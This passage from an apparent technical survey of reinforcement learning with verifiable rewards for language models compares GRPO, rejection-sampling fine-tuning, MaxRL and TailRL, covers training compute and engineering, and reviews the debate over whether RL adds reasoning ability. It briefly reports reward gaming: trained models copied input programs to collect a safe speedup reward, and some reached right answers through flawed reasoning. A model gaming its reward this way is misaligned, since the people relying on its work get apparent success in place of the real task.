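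Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found limits to this kind of forecast in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Meta had reported straight-line gains of this kind for its Muse Spark model.

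Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, but their forecasts diverge after that because the straight line has no ceiling. The mathematics run later followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run leveled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A good fit over a short range is therefore weak evidence of whether a run is close to its ceiling. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and average scores, but much less so for coding and planning.

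### How much compute developers use

Reinforcement learning was at first a small addition to pretraining. In a December 2026 lecture, Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compared the GPU-hours that three models used for each:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
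| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

The company Reflection made Beam, and Thinking Machines made Inkling 2 Small. The last ratio is partly an estimate, because Thinking Machines published how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, since generating samples leaves much of a GPU's capacity idle. But these caveats are far too small to explain the change since DeepSeek-R1. Beam's training drew more than 100 million samples, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero's.

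Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI, combined, divide their compute. In this estimate, reinforcement learning and other post-training rise from 5% of the total in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

### Slow samples, stale samples and mismatched software

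At this scale, Lambert calls reinforcement learning "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem". The simplest training system draws a batch of samples, waits for all of them to finish, and then updates the model. Answers vary widely in length, so most of the hardware sits idle until the slowest few finish. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* says a handful of slow samples can leave hundreds of GPUs idle. Checking answers can also be slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because running the tests took too long, and it reports no large improvement over its earlier V3 model on software engineering benchmarks.

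Hugging Face surveyed 16 open-source training libraries and found that most had adopted the same design. One group of GPUs generates samples continuously, another trains the model, and a buffer between them holds finished samples. Neither group has to wait for the other, but some samples are stale by the time they are used for training, because an older version of the policy generated them.

Khatri and colleagues tested a system of this kind, PipelineRL, which sends new parameters to the generating GPUs after every update, even in the middle of an answer. The beginning and end of a long answer can therefore come from different versions of the model. To limit staleness, the training GPUs pause if they get more than a set number of updates ahead, and a limit of eight worked best. PipelineRL reached a similar performance ceiling to the more common method of drawing a large batch and splitting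 it into several updates, but used much less compute.

Even fresh samples can be off-policy. Generation and training use different software, each optimized for its own job, and small rounding differences give the same token slightly different probabilities. As a result, the probability ratio is not exactly 1 before any update, as it should be. The errors build up over a long answer. If each token's ratio is off by a random 1% or so, the ratio for a 10,000-token answer is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7. Capping the ratio, as CISPO does, limits the effect of these errors but introduces some bias.

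A more direct fix is to make the two programs agree more closely. In both generation and training, Khatri and colleagues used higher-precision (32-bit) arithmetic in the model's last layer, which computes the token probabilities. This change alone raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61 with their initial GRPO-like method. After they switched to CISPO and made their other improvements, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped the larger one.

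## How the three methods differ on the same prompts and checker

Best-of-n selection, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) can all start from the same model, prompts and checker. They differ in how they use the verdicts and when they draw the samples:

| | Best-of-n selection | RFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The answer returned | The model's parameters | The model's parameters |
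| Failed samples | Discarded | Discarded | Made less likely |
| Age of the samples | New for every question | Drawn once, or once per round | Redrawn every few updates |
| When the extra cost falls | On every question | During training | During training |
| Checker needed at deployment | Yes | No | No |

### What each training method maximizes

Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning both train one set of parameters on many prompts, so an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the two methods make this trade-off differently because each raises a different function of the pass rate p.

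Plain policy gradient follows ∇p on average, so it maximizes p itself.

Now suppose that RFT averages the accepted samples for each prompt, so that every prompt with a success counts once. An accepted sample is the answer y with probability π(y)/p. Summing over the correct answers, the average update is

Σ (π(y)/p) ∇ ln π(y) = (1/p) Σ ∇π(y) = ∇p/p = ∇ ln p.

This form of RFT therefore maximizes ln p.

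With large groups, GRPO in effect divides the plain policy gradient by √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the rewards. The result, ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

All three updates point in the direction ∇p for a given prompt. They differ in the weight they put on it:

| Method | Maximizes | Weight on ∇p | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.01, eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
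| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RFT, averaged per prompt | ln p | 1/p | 2 | 100 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2 | about 10 | 2.6 |

The values in the last column are much lower for RFT and GRPO because eight samples from such a hard prompt usually contain no success. RFT then skips the prompt, so the prompt's average weight is pass@8/p = (1 − (1 − p)^8)/p, or about 7.7 instead of 100. Davis and Recht's formula for small groups gives 2.6 for GRPO. With the group sizes that developers use, the methods differ less than they would with unlimited samples.

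To see the effect of the weights, suppose an update would raise the pass rate on a hard prompt from 0.01 to 0.02 and lower it on another prompt from 0.50 to 0.45. The average pass rate falls, so the update is a loss under plain policy gradient. The sum of the logarithms of the pass rates rises by 0.59, so it is a gain under RFT. On GRPO's scale it is a small loss.

GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts the model almost always solves. At p = 0.99 its weight is again about 10, while RFT's is about 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains this as a consequence of evening out noise. An observed pass fraction is noisiest near 0.5, and taking the arcsine of its square root is a standard statistical way to make the noise about equal everywhere. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, maximizes p itself.

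Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. All of them increase with p, so they have the same best policy on a single prompt. A model flexible enough to solve every training prompt would also reach the same optimum under all three. Davis and Recht compare arguments about GRPO and plain policy gradient to arguments about which of two standard loss functions is better for classification, where the answer varies by task.

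The result for RFT depends on averaging within each prompt. Many developers instead fine-tune on all the accepted samples pooled together. Easier prompts then count for more, in proportion to p, which cancels the factor 1/p. The first update therefore has the same average direction as plain policy gradient.

### The logarithm as a sum over pass@k

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ln p is the better target. Their method, MaxRL, rests on a standard series for the logarithm:

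ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Since (1 − p)^k is 1 − pass@k, taking gradients gives

∇ ln p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2)∇pass@2 + (1/3)∇pass@3 + …

Maximizing ln p therefore improves pass@k for every k, with less weight on larger k. Plain policy gradient keeps only the first term, pass@1. Averaging the accepted samples from a group of eight gives the first eight terms, whose combined weight at p = 0.01 is the 7.7 in the table. Drawing more samples makes the estimate less noisy in both methods, but when averaging accepted samples it also adds terms, which changes what the training maximizes.

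MaxRL's code differs from GRPO's by one line, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. If two programs in eight pass, each passing program gets an advantage of +3 and each failing one gets −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. If only one passes, it gets +7 instead of +2.65.

The name refers to maximum likelihood, the usual principle for fitting a model to labeled data. Tajwar and colleagues treat the final answer as the label and the written reasoning as a hidden step. This works well for a mathematics problem with one answer but is less natural for a programming task that many programs solve. Davis and Recht had already pointed out that ln p is not an ordinary likelihood if a prompt has several correct responses.

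Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also maximize the likelihood exactly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed the exact method, while plain policy gradient made little progress from a low starting pass rate. They then trained a very small model on a million mazes, comparing MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a form of plain policy gradient that computes each sample's baseline from the other samples. MaxRL with four samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and with 16 it beat GRPO with 128.

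MaxRL's gains in single-sample accuracy were smaller in the tests on language models. Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. With one sample per problem, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO. In seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs, it also raised pass@k above both GRPO and the base model. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k.

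On GSM8K, with a 360-million-parameter model, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about ten passes through the training data. MaxRL improved more slowly at first and overtook them after about 30 passes, so short runs may miss its advantage. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compared MaxRL, Dr. GRPO and other variants on GSM8K, using a 1-billion-parameter model trained for only 80 steps. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and standard GRPO scored 52.6%. Hou attributes the differences mostly to chance, since two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points.

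*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to checkers that give scores. Any threshold turns a score into a pass-or-fail verdict, so TailRL maximizes the logarithm of the chance of beating a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. Its gradient is the same kind of sum as MaxRL's, with the expected best score among k samples in place of pass@k.

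Suppose the task is to make a program faster, and the reward is 0 for an incorrect program and the speedup for a correct one. Four samples earn 0, 1, 1 and 3. TailRL divides the credit at each reward level equally among the samples that exceed it. The three correct programs split the credit from 0 to 1, and the fastest gets all the credit from 1 to 3. The weights are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2⅓ before subtracting the baseline. The fastest program therefore counts seven times as much as one that matches the original's speed, compared with three times if samples were weighted by raw reward.

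Ramasubramanian and colleagues ran this task with Qwen3-1.7B and C++ programs. Before training, 74.4% of samples were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input program, which earns a safe reward of 1. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 samples was on average no faster than the input. The TailRL model wrote more incorrect programs, but its average reward was 2.92 and its best of 1,024 samples was on average 7.7 times as fast as the input. In a maze task, TailRL's lead over GRPO and RLOO was large when the starting model rarely found the shortest path and small when it often did.

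### Two comparisons with different answers

The formulas describe one update on fresh samples. Two experiments compared full training runs, and their results differ on how much RLVR gains over training on accepted samples.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found little difference. They drew problems from a collection of about 860,000 in mathematics and took four samples for each of 1,024 problems per iteration. Their version of RAFT is RFT with new samples from the latest model at every iteration. RAFT++ adds the probability ratios and clipping that GRPO uses. They tuned every method and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks:

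| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Plain policy gradient, rewards +1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO led RAFT++ by less than a point on both models. RAFT++ learned faster at first, then slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it.

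Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage mainly to discarding prompts on which every sample is wrong. This could explain why GRPO beat plain policy gradient, which gives every sample for such a prompt a reward of −1 and so makes all of them less likely. But RAFT also learns nothing from those prompts, so discarding them cannot explain a lead over RAFT.

The supporting experiment, on the Llama model, is also hard to interpret. Removing the all-wrong prompts from plain policy gradient produced the largest improvement. But subtracting each prompt's mean reward did not help, even though it also sets every advantage on an all-wrong prompt to zero. Either the subtraction hurt performance in some other way, or discarding these prompts is only part of the explanation.

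In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger gap with Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task. A typical problem gives a range of integers, says which to keep and how to transform them, and asks for a result such as the median. Chaudhry trained on three sets of prompts: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of 73 from the mixed group. The curated prompts were those on which the starting model got between one and seven of eight samples right, so GRPO had both right and wrong answers to compare.

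For RFT, Chaudhry drew 192 samples per prompt from the starting model, kept all the distinct correct ones and trained on them for several passes. GRPO drew 19,200 samples over 300 steps, always from the latest model. Both methods trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems when the model always picks its most likely next token, averaged over three runs:

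| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The starting model scored 67.3%, so RFT barely changed this measure. Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated prompts came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29.0% of these, the RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%.

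Two control runs kept GRPO's settings and the mixed prompts but changed the reward. A random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%. With a format reward, given for any stated final answer, right or wrong, accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 78.7% for the matching run with the correctness reward. GRPO's gain therefore depended on the checker's verdicts. Formatting still matters for answers sampled at temperature 1, where the format reward alone raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any of the RFT models reached.

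Chaudhry also ran three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts, drawing new samples from the latest model each time. This raised accuracy by 3.2 points, about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could change accuracy by 2.3 points, only slightly less than this gain. GRPO beat this form of RFT, but the experiment used one synthetic task, one 4-billion-parameter model and three runs per condition, so it does not show that GRPO beats every form.

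### Ruling out explanations for the gap

Chaudhry's data count against several explanations for GRPO's lead over RFT. Poor tuning of RFT is unlikely, because RFT had a 27-run search for good settings and GRPO had none. GRPO drew more samples than RFT on the curated prompts, but its lead was nearly as large on the other two sets, where both drew the same number. GRPO's answers ran past the length limit and scored zero more often, which lowered its score. Even if every cut-off RFT answer were correct and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

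The choice of prompts does not explain the gap either. RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the full mixed set. Chaudhry had predicted that the curated prompts would close most of the gap, because GRPO automatically ignores prompts that always pass or always fail.

The difference in how the two studies measured accuracy doesn't explain the discrepancy either. Xiong and colleagues used samples drawn at temperature 1, and on that measure Chaudhry's gaps are even larger, between 16.6 and 25.1 points.

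Pooling accepted samples across prompts might matter more. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34% of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted samples, or 7%. Limiting the number of samples per prompt might have helped RFT on the hard problems. But GRPO also beat RFT by 8.4 points after training on only easy prompts, those where the starting model got at least six of eight samples right, and the imbalance there was small. Xiong and colleagues also pooled their accepted samples, and RAFT++ still nearly matched GRPO.

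The two remaining differences are that GRPO learns from failures and that it uses fresh samples.

### The value of failed samples

In theory, learning only from successes and learning only from failures have the same expected gradient. Rewarding correct answers with 1 and ignoring the rest gives ∇p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. Penalizing wrong answers with −1 and ignoring the rest gives −∇(1 − p), which is also ∇p. The two differ only in the baseline, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

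The noise differs, however. It is proportional to p when training on successes and to 1 − p when training on failures, by the earlier formula for the average squared length of an update. Training on failures is therefore less noisy when the model is usually right, and training on successes is less noisy when it is usually wrong. The equality also holds only for a small update on fresh samples, but developers make thousands of updates, often several per batch.

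Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, compared training only on successes with training only on failures, using the MATH training problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training only on successes improved single-sample accuracy but lowered pass@k below the base model's for k above 8. Training only on failures raised pass@k above the base model's at nearly every k up to 256 and often matched GRPO. With Qwen3-4B, training only on failures reached 94.0% accuracy on MATH, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, while training only on successes brought no improvement.

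Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how training redistributes probability. Making a correct solution more likely takes probability from everything else, including other correct solutions. When training instead makes a wrong solution less likely, its probability spreads over the alternatives, with more going to those the model already favors. This keeps the samples varied, but it helps only if the model already favors good alternatives.

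That condition does not hold for every model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the test on three models and found that training on both successes and failures worked best. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either kind alone helped, but less than both. A model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 got worse when trained on either kind alone. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on successes taught the model to guess answers without reasoning, and training on failures eventually produced garbled text.

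The slowdown that Xiong and colleagues saw in RAFT++ is also consistent with a loss of variety. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell much faster than GRPO's, and progress slowed once entropy was low. Raising the upper clipping limit, as *DAPO* does, kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++ late in training. Training on failed answers therefore seems to help most in long runs, and raising the clipping limit can provide part of the same benefit.

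Training on failures probably does not account for most of Chaudhry's gap. RAFT++ did not train on failures and finished within a point of GRPO. One of Hou's variants also trained only on successes, sampled anew at every step, and it stayed within the narrow range of the other variants for 80 steps.

### The value of fresh samples

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compared ordinary RFT with an online version that always samples from the latest model. The online version did significantly better on two benchmarks, which is evidence that fresh samples help. GRPO did better still.

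Old samples are especially limiting on hard prompts. If the starting model solves a problem twice in 192 attempts, RFT can only repeat those two solutions, however much the model improves during training. GRPO gets more correct solutions as the pass rate rises. In Chaudhry's mixed set, the starting model produced no correct samples for five of the 100 prompts.

But GRPO can work without drawing new samples often. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) reduced the number of times it draws new samples from 1,024 to four over 4,096 updates. Their version matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and took about two-thirds as long on average. They had to loosen the clipping limits because the usual ones discarded too much of the old data. With that change alone, training collapsed, because the updates kept lowering the probability of failed samples that the model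 had almost stopped writing. So they also ignored a failed sample once any of its tokens had become less than one ten-thousandth as likely as when the model wrote it.

Hou also found that old samples do little harm if training corrects for their age. Making 32 updates from each batch did not reduce accuracy with clipped probability ratios, but reduced it by 3.5 to 6.3 points without clipping. Xiong and colleagues' results support this, since adding ratios and clipping to RAFT raised accuracy by 3.8 points on one model and 1.7 on the other.

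Chaudhry's RFT made no such correction. It also trained on each accepted sample four or eight times, whereas Chaudhry's GRPO runs and Tian and colleagues' method used each sample once. Xiong and colleagues had a very large supply of problems and drew new samples at every iteration. The results therefore most likely disagree because Chaudhry's RFT trained too long on old solutions to a few prompts and, to a lesser extent, because it left out failures. Training on successes alone, redrawn at every step, with Chaudhry's prompts would test this directly. Chaudhry did not run this test, and says that the results do not contradict those of Xiong and colleagues.

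### Selecting an answer or training the model

Chaudhry also measured pass@k, which is the success rate of best-of-n selection with a perfect checker. On 100 of the test problems, the untrained model solved 80.3% with eight samples and 98.0% with 64. After GRPO, a single sample was correct 70.1% to 77.1% of the time on the full test set. Selecting from eight samples of the untrained model therefore worked about as well as training it and sampling once.

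The two can also be combined. With eight samples, the GRPO models solved 87.4% to 92.7% of the problems. With 64 samples, training no longer helped, since the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7% and the RFT models 94.0% to 96.3%. With only 100 problems, differences this small could be due to chance, but they bear on the debate about whether training adds ability.

Which method uses less compute depends on how many questions the model will answer. GRPO used 19,200 samples in training. If it saves seven samples on each later question, it makes up for those after about 2,700 questions. This estimate leaves out the compute for the updates and for the longer answers that the trained models write.

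In Hou's experiment on GSM8K, random checker errors hurt selection more than training. With an accurate checker, selecting from 32 samples raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%, while 80 steps of GRPO raised single-sample accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. Hou then reversed a random 10% of the verdicts. Selection kept only 57% of its gain, but two GRPO runs kept 91% and 106% of theirs. In selection, the user may see a wrong answer because of a single error, whereas training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel. Hou had only one run with the accurate checker for comparison. Real checkers also tend to repeat the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

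## Whether training adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

Single-sample accuracy can rise for two reasons. The trained model may solve problems that the base model would fail even in hundreds of attempts, or it may more reliably solve problems that the base model already solved occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers compare pass@k before and after training, with k in the hundreds.

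Suppose a base model has a pass rate of 10% on every problem in a benchmark. After training, it solves 60% of the problems every time and the rest never. The trained model's pass@k is 60% at every k. The base model's pass@k starts at 10%, overtakes the trained model's at nine samples and is nearly 100% at 64. Training has made the model six times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve 40% of the problems.

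### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves of this shape in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they mainly compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) to versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem on six benchmarks. The trained models led when k was small, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128.

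The trained models mostly solved problems that the base models could also solve. On the 2024 AIME, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a stretch of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

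| GRPO steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in test accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and pass@256 had hardly changed by then. The next 300 steps raised test accuracy by three points but lowered pass@256 by more than four. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results to GRPO. But on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, all six algorithms left pass@256 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model's.

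In contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore hold more ability than its base version shows. Yue and colleagues think reinforcement learning has a different effect because it draws samples only from the model itself, and samples far from what the model usually writes are mostly nonsense and fail.

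### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough samples, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a sample as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that *DAPO* trained from it, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. A smaller DeepSeek model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

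The base model caught up when only final answers were checked, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model kept a clear lead at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and another competition set, AMC23, the base model needed only a few attempts to solve the problems with correct reasoning, so training had little room to improve the results. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because it was trained only on math problems with integer answers.

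Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of samples reason correctly, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.42. Under GRPO, with a large group, a sample with correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +0.97, and one with faulty reasoning gets −0.24. Correct reasoning becomes more common as long as it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. But a faulty solution that happens to end in the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model soon answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still came from flawed reasoning.

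Guessing does not account for all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the models' solutions to the hardest solved problems, those with pass rates below 5%. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six they could classify on the 2024 AIME. Base models also caught up on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. However, the hand checks cover few problems, and Wen and colleagues' result depends on a language model's judgment of long mathematical arguments. If that judge tends to reject sound but untidy reasoning, the result would understate what the base model can do.

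### What pass@k can show

A model that fails a problem in all 256 samples may still be able to solve it. If its pass rate is 0.1%, all 256 samples fail 77% of the time. A success after training therefore shows that the pass rate rose, perhaps greatly, but not that it started at zero. Similarly, a lower pass@256 after training does not prove that the model can no longer produce a solution, because the solution may only have become much rarer.

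The distinction is even less clear for long solutions. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and 256 samples contain a solution only 22% of the time. If training makes each step 90% reliable, the pass rate rises to 35%. The base model could already do every step but rarely completed the whole solution, so whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

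Pass@k is a good measure of how many problems a model can solve with a given number of samples, which matters to anyone using best-of-n selection with a good checker. In Chaudhry's counting task, for instance, the untrained model solved slightly more problems with 64 samples than the GRPO models did. Such comparisons are noisy on small benchmarks. One year's AIME has 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.

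### A few decisions the base model would not make

Another approach is to find where in the answers training made a difference. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-sample accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers using both the base and trained models, comparing each model's most likely token at every position. They sampled from the base model as usual when these tokens matched and inserted the trained model's token when they differed.

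The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, and this increase was about 90% of the full gain. A single inserted token can change everything the base model writes after it. The combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised accuracy to 13.2%, which was about a third of the gain. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points. In a sample of successful answers, most of the changes involved ordinary words. Words such as "Wait", which people often associate with a model checking its work, made up under 3% of the changes, and inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%. The benefit seems to depend on choosing the right word for the right position.

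If training only sharpened the base model's distribution toward answers that were already likely, a sampling method that does the same without training should have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues tested such a method. It added two to four points on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on AIME, where the trained model was far ahead. They limited every method to 8,192 tokens, so allowing longer answers might have changed the result.

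The combined model also did well with many samples:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

By 256 samples, the trained model alone had lost its lead over the base model, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combined model was six points ahead of the trained model, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one to 11 points. It led the base model by almost as much, but that lead could be due to chance. Choosing the base or trained model at random for each whole answer, in proportions that matched the combined model's pass@1, reached only 61.5% at 256 samples.

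This is evidence that the accuracy gained in training does not have to come with a loss of variety. It does not prove that training created solutions the base model could never write. The combined model takes a lot of compute because both models have to run at every token. Zhang and colleagues built it to study the gain, not for practical use.

### Supplying a first success

When every sample for a problem fails, that problem contributes no gradient in GRPO. At a pass rate of 0.1%, this happens in more than 99% of groups of eight samples.

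Training on other problems can still help, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, they classed a question as hard if the base model had failed all 64 attempts at it. Accuracy on these questions rose during training, though more slowly than on the others. The model presumably learned from easier questions first, then began to solve some of the hard ones and could learn from those successes too.

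In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled what the model saw at each stage of training to test when reinforcement learning adds ability. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only if pretraining had covered the task thinly and the reinforcement learning problems were at the edge of what the model could do. If pretraining had covered the task well, the base model already solved nearly everything with 128 samples. This may explain why studies on standard mathematics and coding benchmarks often find no gain in pass@k at large k, while studies on unfamiliar synthetic tasks do find one.

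A hint can let a model sometimes solve a problem that it almost never solves unaided. If the hint raises the pass rate from 0.1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight samples with at least one success rises from under 1% to 57%. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used hints as short as "Pythagorean theorem". GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model, suggested two hints for each problem without having to solve it, and nobody checked them. During training, about half of the samples were generated with a hint in the prompt. Because users will not supply hints, an extra term in the objective then raised the probability of the successful answers given the prompt without a hint.

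On five mathematics benchmarks, this method averaged 48.9% with eight samples per problem. GRPO averaged 45.4% with eight samples and 48.7% with 32. This method used about a third of the computation of the 32-sample GRPO run. Random hints worked better than those ranked most useful, which suggests that the benefit came from trying varied approaches.

A curriculum changes the problems as the model improves. Some theorem-proving systems do this while working on a single theorem, by training on easier variants of it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used three rounds of training on mathematics problems. Each round had three steps:

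1. Draw 256 samples per problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
2. Fine-tune the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it barely solved and ten that it just failed to solve.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that most groups fail completely.

Across five models and three benchmarks, curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a starting model failed to solve a problem in 256 samples. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

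These gains cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the recipe includes another model's solutions. Yue and colleagues had found that such solutions raise the whole pass@k curve. The starting scores are also strangely low. Cai and colleagues measured 20.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B with one sample, but Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of the same model. Many of the early failures may therefore have been answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and learning to fix those would also raise pass@256.

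Longer training may also move the limit. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL, a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, suggested that earlier runs had stopped before real exploration began. It reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also some loss in pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron reported that pass@k improved for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. In Yue and colleagues' run, more steps on the same 2,000 problems steadily lowered pass@256, so extra training does not help by itself, and the choice of problems probably matters more.

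### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing ability, the checker's verdicts may matter less than they appear to. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Rulin Shao and colleagues replaced those verdicts with random rewards when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards, even though random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

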